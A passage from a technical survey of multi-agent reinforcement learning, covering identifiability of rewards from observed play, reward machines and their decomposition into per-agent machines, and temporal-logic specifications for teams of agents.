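The solution is about $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the true values, which rules out both alternative games. If the hunters had shared one temperature and behaved identically, their equations would have been identical to each other, and the observer couldn't have determined $x$ and $y$ individually.

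Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularisation to make the equilibrium unique. This works in zero-sum games but not in general. For example, if both hunters in a stag hunt have a temperature of 0.25, they can settle on hunting the stag either almost always or only about 3% of the time.

Even with a unique equilibrium, the equations determine only average rewards. Two players with ten actions each supply 18 equations, while a zero-sum game between them has 100 unknown rewards. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The behaviour determines the weights if and only if it supplies as many independent equations as there are features. With fewer, the method returns a set of possible rewards that shrinks towards the feasible set as data accumulates. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a zero-sum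 reward is identifiable up to a constant if it splits into a separate term for each player's action. This condition excludes matching pennies and every other game where a player's better action depends on what the opponent does.

The temperature is usually unknown as well. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that doubling all the rewards and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so a careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. They therefore fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. Even if that size is wrong, the method still recovers the correct relative weights of the features.

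Another way to learn more is to watch the same agents in different company. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which depends on its own action and the state, and a level of altruism $\lambda_i$. In a group $g$ of $n$ agents, it maximises

$$R_{g,i} = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne i} r_k$$

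An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ gains from harming others. If the observer sees only one group, each recovered reward can still contain an unknown shaping potential, even if the observer knows the levels of altruism $\lambda_i$. The shaping term cancels only for the transition probabilities that an agent faces with its current partners, so it generally has a visible effect with different partners. If every agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the observer can recover all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Three agents that play in pairs can be enough, since each appears in two of the three pairs.

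Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea in random Markov games and in Overcooked, with chefs who were antisocial but had to work together. They then used the recovered rewards to train more altruistic chefs. When the estimates hadn't separated the chefs' intrinsic rewards from their hostility, policies meant to be altruistic could be adversarial. Estimates from several groups avoided this and produced chefs that behaved as intended, even at levels of altruism absent from the demonstrations.

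## How can a mission with ordered steps be split into one reward per agent?

Some missions have steps that must come in a certain order. A Markov reward can't express these unless the state records what has already happened. For example, the two robots carrying a cable had to choose doors at the second wall that matched their choice at the first. Reward machines add this record. Najib and Perelli used one to time a designer's payments, but a reward machine can also describe a whole mission. A designer can sometimes split a team's machine into a smaller one for each agent, so that each agent can learn its part alone.

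### Adding memory with a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and pays rewards. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$(U, u_I, \Sigma, \delta, \sigma)$$

The states in $U$ represent stages of the mission, $u_I$ is the first stage, and $\Sigma$ is the set of events. If event $e$ occurs in stage $u$, the machine moves to stage $u' = \delta(u, e)$ and gives a reward of $\sigma(u, u')$. If $u$ has no transition for $e$, the machine stays in $u$ and gives no reward. The designer also writes a labelling function, which turns what happens in the environment into events. Neary and colleagues use machines that give a reward of 1 when the mission is complete and 0 before that.

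For example, the lone robot that passed a wall twice had to use each door once, in either order. Its machine has four states, the last of which is "done":

| Machine state | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither door used | move to "left door used" | move to "right door used" |
| Left door used | stay | move to "done", reward 1 |
| Right door used | move to "done", reward 1 | stay |

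The contradiction that ruled out a Markov reward for this mission disappears if the robot also observes the machine's state, because the two opposite rankings of left and right then apply to different states. In general, the designer replaces each state $s$ with a pair $(s, u)$, and the reward becomes

$$R\big((s,u),\, a,\, (s',u')\big) = \sigma(u, u')$$

The reward in the enlarged MDP depends only on the current step, so it is Markov again. According to *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (2021), the enlarged MDP gives every sequence of events the same reward as the original history-dependent function, and any policy for it earns the same expected reward in the original problem. The single-agent guarantees therefore apply, but the number of states grows by a factor of $|U|$, the number of reward machine states.

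Knowing the machine also speeds up learning, because a single step of experience can update the action values for every machine state. If the robot goes right when it has already used the left door, the learner can also work out that the same move at the start of the mission would have led to "right door used" and earned no reward. Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

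### The mission with three buttons

A central controller could use the same method for a team, but Neary and colleagues calculated that it would have to store about two billion values for three agents on a ten-by-ten grid. They therefore split the team's machine into one machine per agent.

In their main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red barrier blocks its way. Yellow and green barriers block agents 2 and 3. Pressing a button opens the barrier of the same colour. Agent 1 can press the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to the green one, which in turn lets agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 must then stand on the red button together to let agent 1 through. The team's machine has eight states:

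| State | Progress so far | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing pressed | yellow pressed → 1 |
| 1 | Yellow pressed | green pressed → 2 |
| 2 | Green pressed, nobody on red | agent 2 steps on red → 3; agent 3 steps on red → 4 |
| 3 | Only agent 2 on red | agent 3 steps on → 5; agent 2 steps off → 2 |
| 4 | Only agent 3 on red | agent 2 steps on → 5; agent 3 steps off → 2 |
| 5 | Both on red | red pressed → 6; agent 2 steps off → 4; agent 3 steps off → 3 |
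| 6 | Red pressed | agent 1 reaches the goal → 7, reward 1 |
| 7 | Mission complete | none |

The designer next decides which events each agent observes. Agent 1 observes the yellow button, the red button and the goal. It doesn't need to observe the green button or who is standing on the red one. Agent 2 observes the yellow, green and red buttons and its own steps on and off the red button. Agent 3 observes the green and red buttons and its own steps on and off the red one.

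An agent's machine is the projection of the team's machine onto the events it observes. To construct it, the designer merges the states that the agent can't tell apart:

1. If an event the agent doesn't observe leads from one state to another, merge the two states.
2. If two merged states each have a transition for the same observed event, merge the states those transitions lead to. Repeat until nothing changes.

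For agent 1, the press of the green button is invisible, so states 1 and 2 merge. The steps on and off the red button are invisible too, so states 3, 4 and 5 join them. The yellow button separates state 0 from this group, the red button separates the group from state 6, and the goal separates state 6 from state 7. Only one transition leaves the merged group, so the second rule changes nothing. Agent 1's machine therefore has four states:

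$$\{0\} \xrightarrow{\text{yellow}} \{1,2,3,4,5\} \xrightarrow{\text{red}} \{6\} \xrightarrow{\text{goal}} \{7\}$$

In words, agent 1 should press the yellow button, wait for the red one, then go to the goal. The same rules give the other two machines, in which stepping off the red button undoes the step labelled "on":

$$\text{Agent 2:}\quad \{0\} \xrightarrow{\text{yellow}} \{1\} \xrightarrow{\text{green}} \{2,4\} \xrightarrow{\text{on}} \{3,5\} \xrightarrow{\text{red}} \{6,7\}$$

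$$\text{Agent 3:}\quad \{0,1\} \xrightarrow{\text{green}} \{2,3\} \xrightarrow{\text{on}} \{4,5\} \xrightarrow{\text{red}} \{6,7\}$$

An agent earns its reward of 1 when it enters the group that contains state 7. Agents 2 and 3 therefore earn theirs as soon as the red button is pressed, even if agent 1 then gets lost on the way to the goal. With a shared reward, they would earn nothing until agent 1 arrived.

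### When is a split valid?

Merging states loses information, so the separate machines may allow behaviour that the team's machine does not. To check this, the designer combines the agents' machines into one that runs them in parallel. An event moves only the machines of the agents that observe it, and only if each of those machines has a transition for it. The split is valid if the combined machine is bisimilar to the team's machine.

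Two machines are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that the initial states are a pair and, in every pair, either both states complete the mission or neither does. Any event that moves one machine from a paired state must also move the other, and the two new states must again be a pair. Two bisimilar machines run on the same events can therefore always take the same next events, and they finish at the same time.

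The button mission passes the test. For example, after the yellow and green buttons have been pressed, the agents' machines are in $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. State 2 is the only team state in all three groups, so this combination corresponds to state 2. The three machines have $4 \times 5 \times 4 = 80$ combinations of states, but only eight can occur, and each of those eight corresponds to a different state of the team's machine.

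Neary and colleagues prove that, if a split is valid, a sequence of events completes the team's mission exactly when the events each agent observes complete that agent's machine. A program can check validity in time proportional to the number of events times the total number of states in the team's machine and the machine that combines all the agents' machines. But the number of states in the combined machine can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

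### A mission that fails the test

*Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009) gives a mission with only two events that has no valid split when each agent observes one of them. Suppose robot 1 must cut the power before robot 2 opens an electrical panel. Each robot observes only its own action, so robot 1's machine is "cut the power", robot 2's is "open the panel", and neither contains the order. If robot 2 opens the panel first and robot 1 then cuts the power, both robots receive a reward of 1, but the team's machine gives none.

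The designer can fix the split by letting robot 2 observe the power cut. Robot 2's machine becomes "power cut, then open the panel", and the combined machine allows only the correct order. Letting robot 1 observe the opening would also pass the test, but it is less useful because robot 2 would have to ask robot 1 after opening the panel whether the opening counted.

*Communicate only when necessary* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) describes a general procedure for such repairs. It uses four conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for a valid split. The first two require that some agent observe both events whenever the choice between them or their order matters. In the button mission, the order of the yellow and green buttons matters, and agent 2 observes both. No agent observes both agent 2 and agent 3 stepping onto the red button, but none needs to, because they can do so in either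 order. The other two require that the separate machines together neither allow a forbidden sequence nor block a permitted one.

The procedure first removes unnecessary sharing and then adds shared events until the split is valid. It works for any mission written as a deterministic automaton. If every agent observes every event, the split is always valid, but each agent's machine is then a copy of the team's. Minimizing communication is hard because sharing one event can create a new violation that requires sharing another, and finding the smallest set of shared events may take an exhaustive search.

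### From individual success to team success

If there is no discounting, the value of a machine that pays 1 on completion is the probability of completing it. Let $V$ be the team's value and $V_i$ the value of agent $i$'s machine, both under the same joint policy. With a valid split, the team succeeds exactly when every agent does, so $V$ can't exceed the smallest $V_i$. The team's probability of failure is at most the sum of the agents' probabilities of failure:

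$$1 - V \le \sum_i (1 - V_i)$$

Rearranging this for $n$ agents gives Neary and colleagues' bounds:

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_i V_i - (n-1)\Big\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_i V_i$$

If three agents each complete their part 95% of the time, the team succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. With ten such agents, the lower bound falls to 50%. If each of the ten succeeds only 90% of the time, the lower bound is zero, so the guarantee is of little use for large teams unless every member is very reliable.

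The bounds must be calculated from the agents' success rates when the whole team acts together, because an agent that always completes its part in solo training may still wait forever for a teammate in the real mission. They also require undiscounted rewards. Neary and colleagues' experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies a reward 20 steps away by about 0.12, so the values their agents learned were not probabilities of success.

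Two further assumptions concern the environment. Each agent's movements may depend only on its own state and action, except for changes that come with shared events, such as a barrier opening. This excludes the two doors, where one robot can block the other. The agents must also synchronise on shared events. When agent 1 detects that the yellow button has been pressed, it checks that agent 2 has detected this too, and both machines move on only if it has.

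### Training each agent alone

These assumptions let Neary and colleagues train each agent without its teammates. Whenever an agent reached a point where a shared event could occur, the program simulated the others' confirmation with probability 0.3 per step, as if they always did their part after a short wait. Training alone removes the problem of teammates changing their behaviour while an agent is learning.

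The original experiments used a ten-by-ten grid on which agents slipped to a neighbouring cell on 2% of moves. The agents stored their action values in tables. In the rendezvous missions, all the agents had to meet at one point and then go to separate goals. With two agents, the split method learned more than ten times as fast as a central controller, though hierarchical learners, which choose among subtasks such as "go to the goal", did slightly better.

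With ten agents, the split method learned the mission quickly. Neither hierarchical learners nor independent Q-learners learned to complete it in the training allowed. Both had extra memory of whether the meeting had taken place and whether each agent had reached its goal, so a lack of memory doesn't explain their failure. In the button mission, the split method's final policy was 20 steps faster than the hierarchical learners'.

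These results, each from ten runs, show that the method can work for a larger team when the mission suits it. A rendezvous needs little interaction because the agents only have to meet once. The designer had also supplied the correct machine and the events each agent should observe.

### Sequences that can't happen

The validity test rejects some splits that would work in practice, because it considers every sequence of events that the machines allow, including sequences that cannot occur in the environment. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the test by using knowledge about which events can follow which.

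In one example, agent 1 must close a leaking pipe ($P$) and unlock a door ($D$). Agent 2 must wait until the door is unlocked and then start a generator ($G$). If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the mission fails. Agent 1 observes $P$ and $D$, and agent 2 observes $D$ and $G$. This split is invalid because the sequence $DGP$ earns each agent 1 but earns the team 0. Agent 1 has unlocked the door and closed the pipe, and agent 2 has started the generator after the door was unlocked, but the pipe was still leaking when the generator started.

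However, agent 1 has to go down a one-way ramp to reach the door, so it can't return to the pipe afterwards. $DGP$ can never happen. The designer writes this knowledge as a rule in temporal logic, "after $D$, never $P$", and converts it into an automaton $C$ that accepts only sequences that obey the rule. The relaxed test combines both sides with $C$ before comparing them:

$$\mathcal{R} \parallel C \;\cong\; (\mathcal{R}_1 \parallel \dots \parallel \mathcal{R}_n) \parallel C$$

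Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the team's machine, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is agent $i$'s machine, $\parallel$ runs machines in parallel, and $\cong$ means "is bisimilar to". Corazza and colleagues prove that the bounds on the team's value still hold, and that every split that passes the original test also passes the relaxed one.

The designer could also have fixed this split by letting agent 2 observe the pipe, but that would require an extra message during the mission. The relaxed test avoids this message but relies on the rule being true. If agent 1 could climb back up the ramp, both agents could again earn their rewards in a failed mission.

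The same knowledge can shorten training. Once agent 1 has unlocked the door without closing the pipe, it can no longer earn a reward, so the program ends the episode. Over 50 runs, agents that trained separately with this knowledge needed about a tenth as many steps to converge as a central controller did. The central controller also learned faster with this knowledge, so the gain did not come from the split alone.

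### Choosing a split during training

A mission may have many valid splits, and the best one often depends on a layout the designer doesn't know. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) have the agents try several splits while they learn. Their method also drops the assumption that agents can't interfere with one another.

In one of their missions, any two of three robots must meet at headquarters, and the team must then visit a red and a yellow station in either order. A hazardous region around the stations admits only one robot at a time. Suppose one robot has to visit the yellow station and another the red one. The first robot can complete its part and then stay in the region, blocking the second. The split is still valid, because validity concerns only sequences of events. But the first robot has no reason to leave, and training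 alone would not reveal this problem.

Shah and colleagues address this with two changes. All the robots train together, and each observes the state of the team's machine as well as its own. Each robot also earns a small reward when the team completes the mission, in addition to the main reward for its own part. The first robot can then learn to leave the region.

The method starts with ten valid candidate splits that give the agents few events to observe and divide those events evenly among them. At the start of each episode, it picks the split with the highest score, which combines the agents' recent rewards under that split with a bonus for splits it has rarely tried. One neural network controls all the agents and receives the chosen split as an input, so what an agent learns under one split can help with another. For example, a robot that has learned to reach headquarters can use that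 skill in any split that sends it there.

Averaged over five runs, the method did better than two alternatives in all five environments. One alternative used a split fixed before training, and the other gave every agent the team's whole machine. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its curves show the best of the ten candidates at each point in training.

When the robots could not observe the state of the team's machine, they mostly failed the mission with the hazardous region. In environments where agents didn't obstruct one another, removing this information made little difference. The test left the small team reward in place, so it doesn't show how much that reward contributed. The number of candidate splits also mattered, because with very few, a good one might not be among them, and with very many, the agents spent too long exploring.

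### Generating the machines from a logical statement

In all these methods, somebody still has to write the team's machine. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generate it from a short statement of the mission. For the three buttons, the statement is

$$\langle\langle \text{all agents} \rangle\rangle\; \top\; \mathcal{U}\; \text{Goal}$$

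It means that the agents together have a strategy that keeps the condition on the left true until they reach the goal. The symbol $\top$ is always true, so here they only have to reach the goal. Replacing it with "nothing is broken" would add a safety condition. (Missions that don't fix the agents' roles in advance need other forms of temporal logic.)

The designer also provides a simplified model of the environment that lists what each agent can do and observe. For the buttons, the model has five states, one for each stage from "nothing pressed" to "goal reached". A program called a model checker then searches for a joint strategy that satisfies the statement and in which each agent acts the same way in any two states it can't tell apart. The sequence of states under this strategy becomes the team's machine. Merging the states that an agent can't tell apart gives that agent's machine.

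Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agents' machines together give the same reward as the team's machine on every sequence of events that follows the strategy, so the designer doesn't need to check for bisimilarity. However, the simplified model must include only steps that the agents have some way of carrying out in the real environment.

Agents learned the button mission and the ten-agent rendezvous about as quickly with the generated machines as with Neary and colleagues' handwritten ones. For a larger team, splitting the mission moved the difficulty from learning to planning. A team of 25 agents learned the rendezvous in a similar number of steps to the team of ten, but the model checker took 23 hours to find a strategy.

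Varricchione and colleagues also tested the method in WaterWorld, where two agents must catch three targets in a continuous space in a set order, and must catch the last one together. Agents trained separately with generated reward machines learned two versions of this mission, while a pair trained together on the team's reward never completed either. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the mission, because the second pair also had no reward machine to track its progress.

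A generated machine also commits the agents to one strategy, even if others would work. In one test, a single agent had to bring coffee and mail to an office. The handwritten machine allowed it to collect them in either order, but the generated one required the mail first. The agent learned faster from the generated machine with ordinary Q-learning, but faster from the handwritten one with the method that updates every machine state at each step. Varricchione and colleagues suggest generating machines that allow several strategies, but a team would then have to agree on which one to follow, like the two robots choosing between doors.

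## How can a mission be written when roles are not fixed in advance?

The reward machine for the three buttons assigned each button to particular agents, but often a designer doesn't mind who does what. A shop needs four open checkouts, whoever works at them, and the two robots at the wall only have to use different doors. An automaton that lists every acceptable assignment soon becomes unmanageable. With temporal logic, the designer instead writes conditions that every acceptable run must meet. Researchers have extended temporal logic so that a formula can leave the choice of agents open.

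### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, or LTL, in 1977 for checking computer programs. Its formulas describe a run as a sequence of steps. They start from propositions, which are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the desk". They combine these with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators about time:

- $\mathsf F\,\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
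- $\mathsf G\,\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ is true at every step from now on.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathsf U\,\varphi_2$ (until): $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some step, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before that.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a shelf to a desk. It must collect a scanner before it goes to the shelf, and it must never cross the wet floor:

$$\mathsf G\,\neg\text{wet} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{shelf}\;\mathsf U\;\text{scanner}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf F\,(\text{shelf} \wedge \mathsf F\,\text{desk})$$

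A dry run from the scanner to the shelf to the desk satisfies this formula. A run from the scanner to the desk to the shelf satisfies it only if the robot then returns to the desk.

If every run has a fixed length, the designer can give a run a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. To compute this reward, a program turns the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, much like a reward machine. Some missions never end, such as $\mathsf{GF}\,\text{desk}$, which requires the robot to keep returning to the desk. For these, researchers often count how many times the automaton visits an accepting state.

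### What plain LTL lacks for a group

Suppose any one of three robots may do the parcel mission. The designer has to write out the whole formula once for each robot and join the copies with "or". If the designer instead kept a single formula and replaced "shelf" with "robot 1, 2 or 3 is at the shelf", and did the same for the desk, the formula would be satisfied even if one robot collected the parcel and another arrived at the desk with nothing.

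Requirements that involve counting are awkward to write in LTL too. "At least four of the six checkouts are open" becomes a list of the 15 possible sets of four, and "at least ten of twenty" becomes a list of 184,756 sets. LTL also treats the system as a single, fully observable whole, so a formula may depend on a fact that the agent concerned can't see.

An earlier extension, *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents* (2024), deals with the first problem by attaching numbered labels to actions. The same agents must carry out all actions with the same label, but the designer doesn't say which agents. A follow-up, *Online Resynthesis of High-Level Collaborative Tasks for Robots with Changing Capabilities* (2024), lets the designer set a minimum number of robots for each label and forbid a robot from combining certain labels.

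### TeamingLTL

Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, put teams into the logic itself. In their language, TeamingLTL, each proposition refers to what an individual agent can sense or do, and "shelf" on its own means that at least one agent in the group is at the shelf. New operators narrow this down:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf A\,\varphi$ | A single agent satisfies all of $\varphi$ |
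| $\mathsf E\,\varphi$ | Every agent in the group satisfies $\varphi$ |
| $[\psi]$ | A team satisfies $\psi$ and shares no members with other teams at the same level |
| $c\,\psi$ | $c$ separate teams each satisfy $\psi$ |
| $\{\psi\}$ | A team satisfies $\psi$ if it has any members |

Putting $\mathsf A$ in front of the parcel mission ensures that one robot does all of it. For the two doors, $[\text{left}] \wedge [\text{right}]$ requires a different robot at each door without specifying which robot goes to which door.

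One of Fawcett and Konidaris's examples concerns a dispatcher who sends out police, medics and firefighters. The rule for a major traffic accident is

$$\text{crash} \;\rightarrow\; \big([\,3\,\text{police} \wedge \text{medic} \wedge \text{fire}\,]\;\mathsf U\;\mathsf E\,\neg\text{crash}\big)$$

If there is a crash, a team must stay on duty until every agent agrees that the crash is over. The team needs three different agents on police duty, because the number 3 creates three subteams with no members in common. It also needs somebody on medical duty and somebody on fire duty. A second crash has its own copy of the rule, and the square brackets stop the two teams from sharing members. But "medic" and "fire" have no brackets, so the formula alone would allow a police officer to also serve as the medic. The designer has to rule this out with more brackets or in the model of what each agent can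 do.

A program then translates the formula into ordinary LTL. It adds a proposition $m_{i,T}$ for "agent $i$ belongs to team $T$", and inside the team it replaces "medic" with

$$\bigvee_i \,(m_{i,T} \wedge \text{medic}_i)$$

It also adds the condition that $T$ has at least one member. Existing software can then choose the members along with the actions. The number of terms grows roughly as $n^d$ for $n$ agents and operators nested $d$ deep, so doubling the number of agents quadruples it when $d = 2$.

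The position of "always" ($\mathsf G$) determines whether the choice of agents is permanent. In $2\,\mathsf{A}\,\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, the same two agents must follow $\varphi$ forever. Fawcett and Konidaris use this form to have two robots collect cans and two others collect boxes. In $\mathsf G\,(4\,\text{working})$, four agents must be working at every step, but which four can change.

One example applies the second formula to six cashiers who each take one half-hour break in a four-hour shift. Three of them want their break after two hours, which would leave only three at work for four teams, and the software reports that the schedule fails. Moving one of those breaks to the last half-hour fixes it. If the teams had to stay the same for the whole shift, no schedule would work, because at least two teams would have a single member and nobody to cover that member's break.

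A short formula doesn't make the controller easier to find. In a recycling collection task, Fawcett and Konidaris could generate a central controller for up to eight robots before the computation became too slow.

### What each robot can check for itself

In *DistSPECTRL*, Eappen and Jagannathan study robots that have to learn their mission, and they separate local objectives from global ones. A robot can check a local objective from its own state, while a global objective depends on the state of the whole team. In one of their examples, warehouse robots do their own errands but must all gather in one place for an inspection. If gathering were a local objective, the robots could meet it by visiting the place at different times.

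This separation saves a lot of memory. A central automaton that tracks $K$ stages of local work for $N$ robots needs about $K^N$ states, or 59,049 for three stages and ten robots. If each robot tracks its own progress, the robots need $NK$ states in total, or 30 in the same example.

The robots still have to agree when the mission offers a choice. Suppose they may either visit $P$ individually and then gather at $Q$, or visit $P'$ individually and then gather at $Q'$. If some go to $P$ and others to $P'$, they will never gather, so they must agree on an option before the first local step. Eappen and Jagannathan's method finds such points in the automaton, where the robots wait for one another and choose by majority vote.

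With three robots, the method satisfied four navigation missions in 97% to 99.6% of tests. Robots that couldn't observe their own stage of the mission never completed three of the four. A central controller succeeded in 91% to 100% of tests, but it failed completely on a StarCraft mission with eight agents, where separate tracking succeeded 87% of the time. The robots still need information about the whole team during the mission to check global objectives.

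For larger teams, Eappen and Jagannathan first train small groups on the mission and then merge them, which requires that a small group can complete the mission. If the mission is to collect fifty fruits and each of ten robots can carry five, the robots can't train in pairs because a pair can carry only ten. The language also gives every robot the same local objectives, so it can't specify a team of three police officers and a medic.

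### Promises that depend on other promises

When agents have different abilities, a designer can write an assume/guarantee contract for each part of the mission, stating what that part needs and what it must deliver, and decide later who does it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the basic form as $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$, which means that whenever component $M$ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption $A$, the system also guarantees $P$. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves for communicating programs that if $M_1$ achieves $P$ with any partner that behaves as $A$ describes, and $M_2$ always behaves that way, then $M_1$ and $M_2$ together achieve $P$.

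Circular promises need more care. Suppose two robots each hold one half of a double gate, and each promises to open its half eventually if the other half eventually opens:

$$\mathsf F\,\text{open}_2 \rightarrow \mathsf F\,\text{open}_1, \qquad \mathsf F\,\text{open}_1 \rightarrow \mathsf F\,\text{open}_2$$

If both robots wait forever, neither breaks its promise, but the gate stays shut. Circular promises not to do something can avoid this problem. If each robot promises to stay out of a doorway at the next step as long as the other has stayed out so far, and both start outside, neither can be the first to enter.

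The usual remedy is to break the circle. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) constructs contracts whose "eventually" promises can depend on one another but never in a circle. *TaDA Live* (2019) arranges the obligations of parallel programs in layers. A program may rely on another's obligation only if that obligation is in a lower layer than all of its own, so one of the two robots would have to open its half without waiting. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) lets two components of a system that involves chance rely on each other if one of them also keeps its promise unconditionally.

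### Contracts for agents that learn

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) adapts contracts to reinforcement learning. In its main example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze as they would in chess, and must press plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne. An automaton tracks the team's progress, and each contract covers one or more of its events. For each event, the contract specifies a time limit, a required probability of success, and the event that should follow. Each contract also includes an automaton that tracks whether each event may still be needed, is possible now, or can no longer be needed.

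The contract doesn't name a piece, and it treats two presses of the same plate as separate events. The knight can therefore press the yellow plate the first time, when only a piece that jumps over walls can reach it, and the rook can press it the second time.

Klukas and Neary's contracts add up to the team's mission under these conditions:

- No event belongs to two contracts.
- The assignment of agents is feasible. For example, the knight can't hold down two plates at once.
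- The contracts cover every event that the team may attempt.
- The team attempts one event at a time, and idle agents don't interfere.

If the order of events is fixed and each promise holds from every situation in which its event could begin, the team's probability of success is at least the product of the promised probabilities. Six events at 99% each give at least 94%. The agents can't get stuck waiting for one another to keep their promises, because only one event is in progress at a time and its agents don't depend on anyone else's promise. But running one event at a time also prevents the agents from working in parallel.

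During training, a program assigns an agent to each event, trains the agent, measures how often it succeeds and revises the assignments. In the maze, the king pressed the yellow plate in 1% of tests and reached the throne in 55%. The program switched the team to another route and later assigned two of the plates on that route to the knight. The six success rates reported for the final plan multiply to about 96%. These rates are estimates from sampled starting positions and come from a single training run.

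On three other tasks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test. In short timing runs, the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Klukas and Neary's agents stored their action values in tables while the others trained neural networks, so the contracts may not have caused the difference.

### Moving a policy from one agent to a group

Contracts let a team reuse a policy for a particular event, but it would be more convenient to train one agent to follow many formulas and then put copies of it in a group. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an environment where agents move among coloured zones, using formulas that name the agents, such as "agent 1 reaches blue and later green".

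Of the five single-agent methods they studied, they could use three in groups. GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL all break a formula into a sequence of subgoals, each with zones to reach and zones to avoid. A central coordinator can give each agent its part of the current subgoal and track the whole formula. The other two methods, LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings, give the policy a numerical summary of the whole formula, and it is unclear how to divide such a summary between agents. The success rates were:

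| Mission | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, formulas like those in training | 85% | 84% | 98% |
| Two agents with separate missions | 60% | 63% | 80% |
| Two agents that must be in the same zone together | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| Two agents with a mixture of both | 63% | 57% | 80% |

With separate missions, the team succeeds only if both agents do. Two independent agents that each succeed 98% of the time would both succeed 96% of the time, so this requirement explains little of GenZ-LTL's fall to 80%. The coordinator may have contributed, because it always took the shortest path through the automaton, even if another path would have divided the work better. The test also ignored collisions, so real robots may score lower.

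Some formulas are beyond all three methods because an agent would have to know how another is getting on. Guo and colleagues give two examples. In one, all the agents must arrive at their targets at exactly the same moment. In the other, an agent must hold back until a teammate has finished part of its task, as in

$$\neg\text{room}_2\;\mathsf U\;\text{inspected}_1$$

Robot 2 must stay out of the room until robot 1 has inspected it. A policy trained alone can learn to reach the room, but it receives no information about the inspection. (When two agents only have to be in a zone together, the one that arrives first can wait there.)

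### Planning for new team formulas

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, provide the missing information through a central planner. A mission in their system has a formula for each agent and requirements that link the agents:

| Requirement | Meaning | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\ \text{Req}\ \beta$ | $\alpha$ can't happen before $\beta$ | $\neg\alpha\;\mathsf U\;\beta$ |
| $\text{Sync}[I, \alpha, m]$ | At least $m$ agents in $I$ satisfy $\alpha$ at the same step | $\mathsf F\bigwedge_{i \in K} \alpha_i$ for some set $K$ of $m$ agents |
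| $\text{Async}[I, \alpha, m]$ | At least $m$ agents in $I$ satisfy $\alpha$, perhaps at different steps | $\bigwedge_{i \in K} \mathsf F\,\alpha_i$ for some set $K$ of $m$ agents |

A fourth operator, EachReq, requires $\beta$ before every new occurrence of $\alpha$. Sync and Async do not specify which agents make up the required number. The individual formulas are still assigned to particular agents, so SpecMAGIC fixes more in advance than TeamingLTL does.

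In one two-robot mission, robot 1 must reach magenta without entering blue first, and robot 2 must reach blue without entering yellow first. Robot 1 can't enter magenta until robot 2 has reached blue, and both robots must be in green together at some point. One valid plan sends robot 2 to blue while robot 1 stays out of blue and magenta, then sends robot 1 to magenta, then both to green.

To find such plans, the planner breaks each formula and requirement into possible sequences of subgoals. It builds a plan by repeatedly choosing the next subgoals at random and rejects any combination in which reaching one subgoal would break another's "avoid" condition. Guo and colleagues prove that every plan it returns satisfies the mission, and that if a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. When the agents make progress, the planner updates the plan.

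The agents train on random subgoals in the same space, never on whole formulas, and each learns from its own success, violations and collisions. Guo and colleagues avoid a shared reward because two agents with the same subgoals may be free to finish separately in one mission but have to finish together in another.

They compared SpecMAGIC with ACC-MARL, which gives each agent a summary of everyone's individual missions and can't handle the linking requirements. With three agents, the success rates were:

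| Method and formulas | Individual missions | With order | With counts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC-MARL, formulas like those in its training | 21% | – | – | – |
| SpecMAGIC, same formulas | 95% | 94% | 95% | 91% |
| ACC-MARL, longer formulas | 4% | – | – | – |
| SpecMAGIC, longer formulas | 96% | 84% | 94% | 83% |

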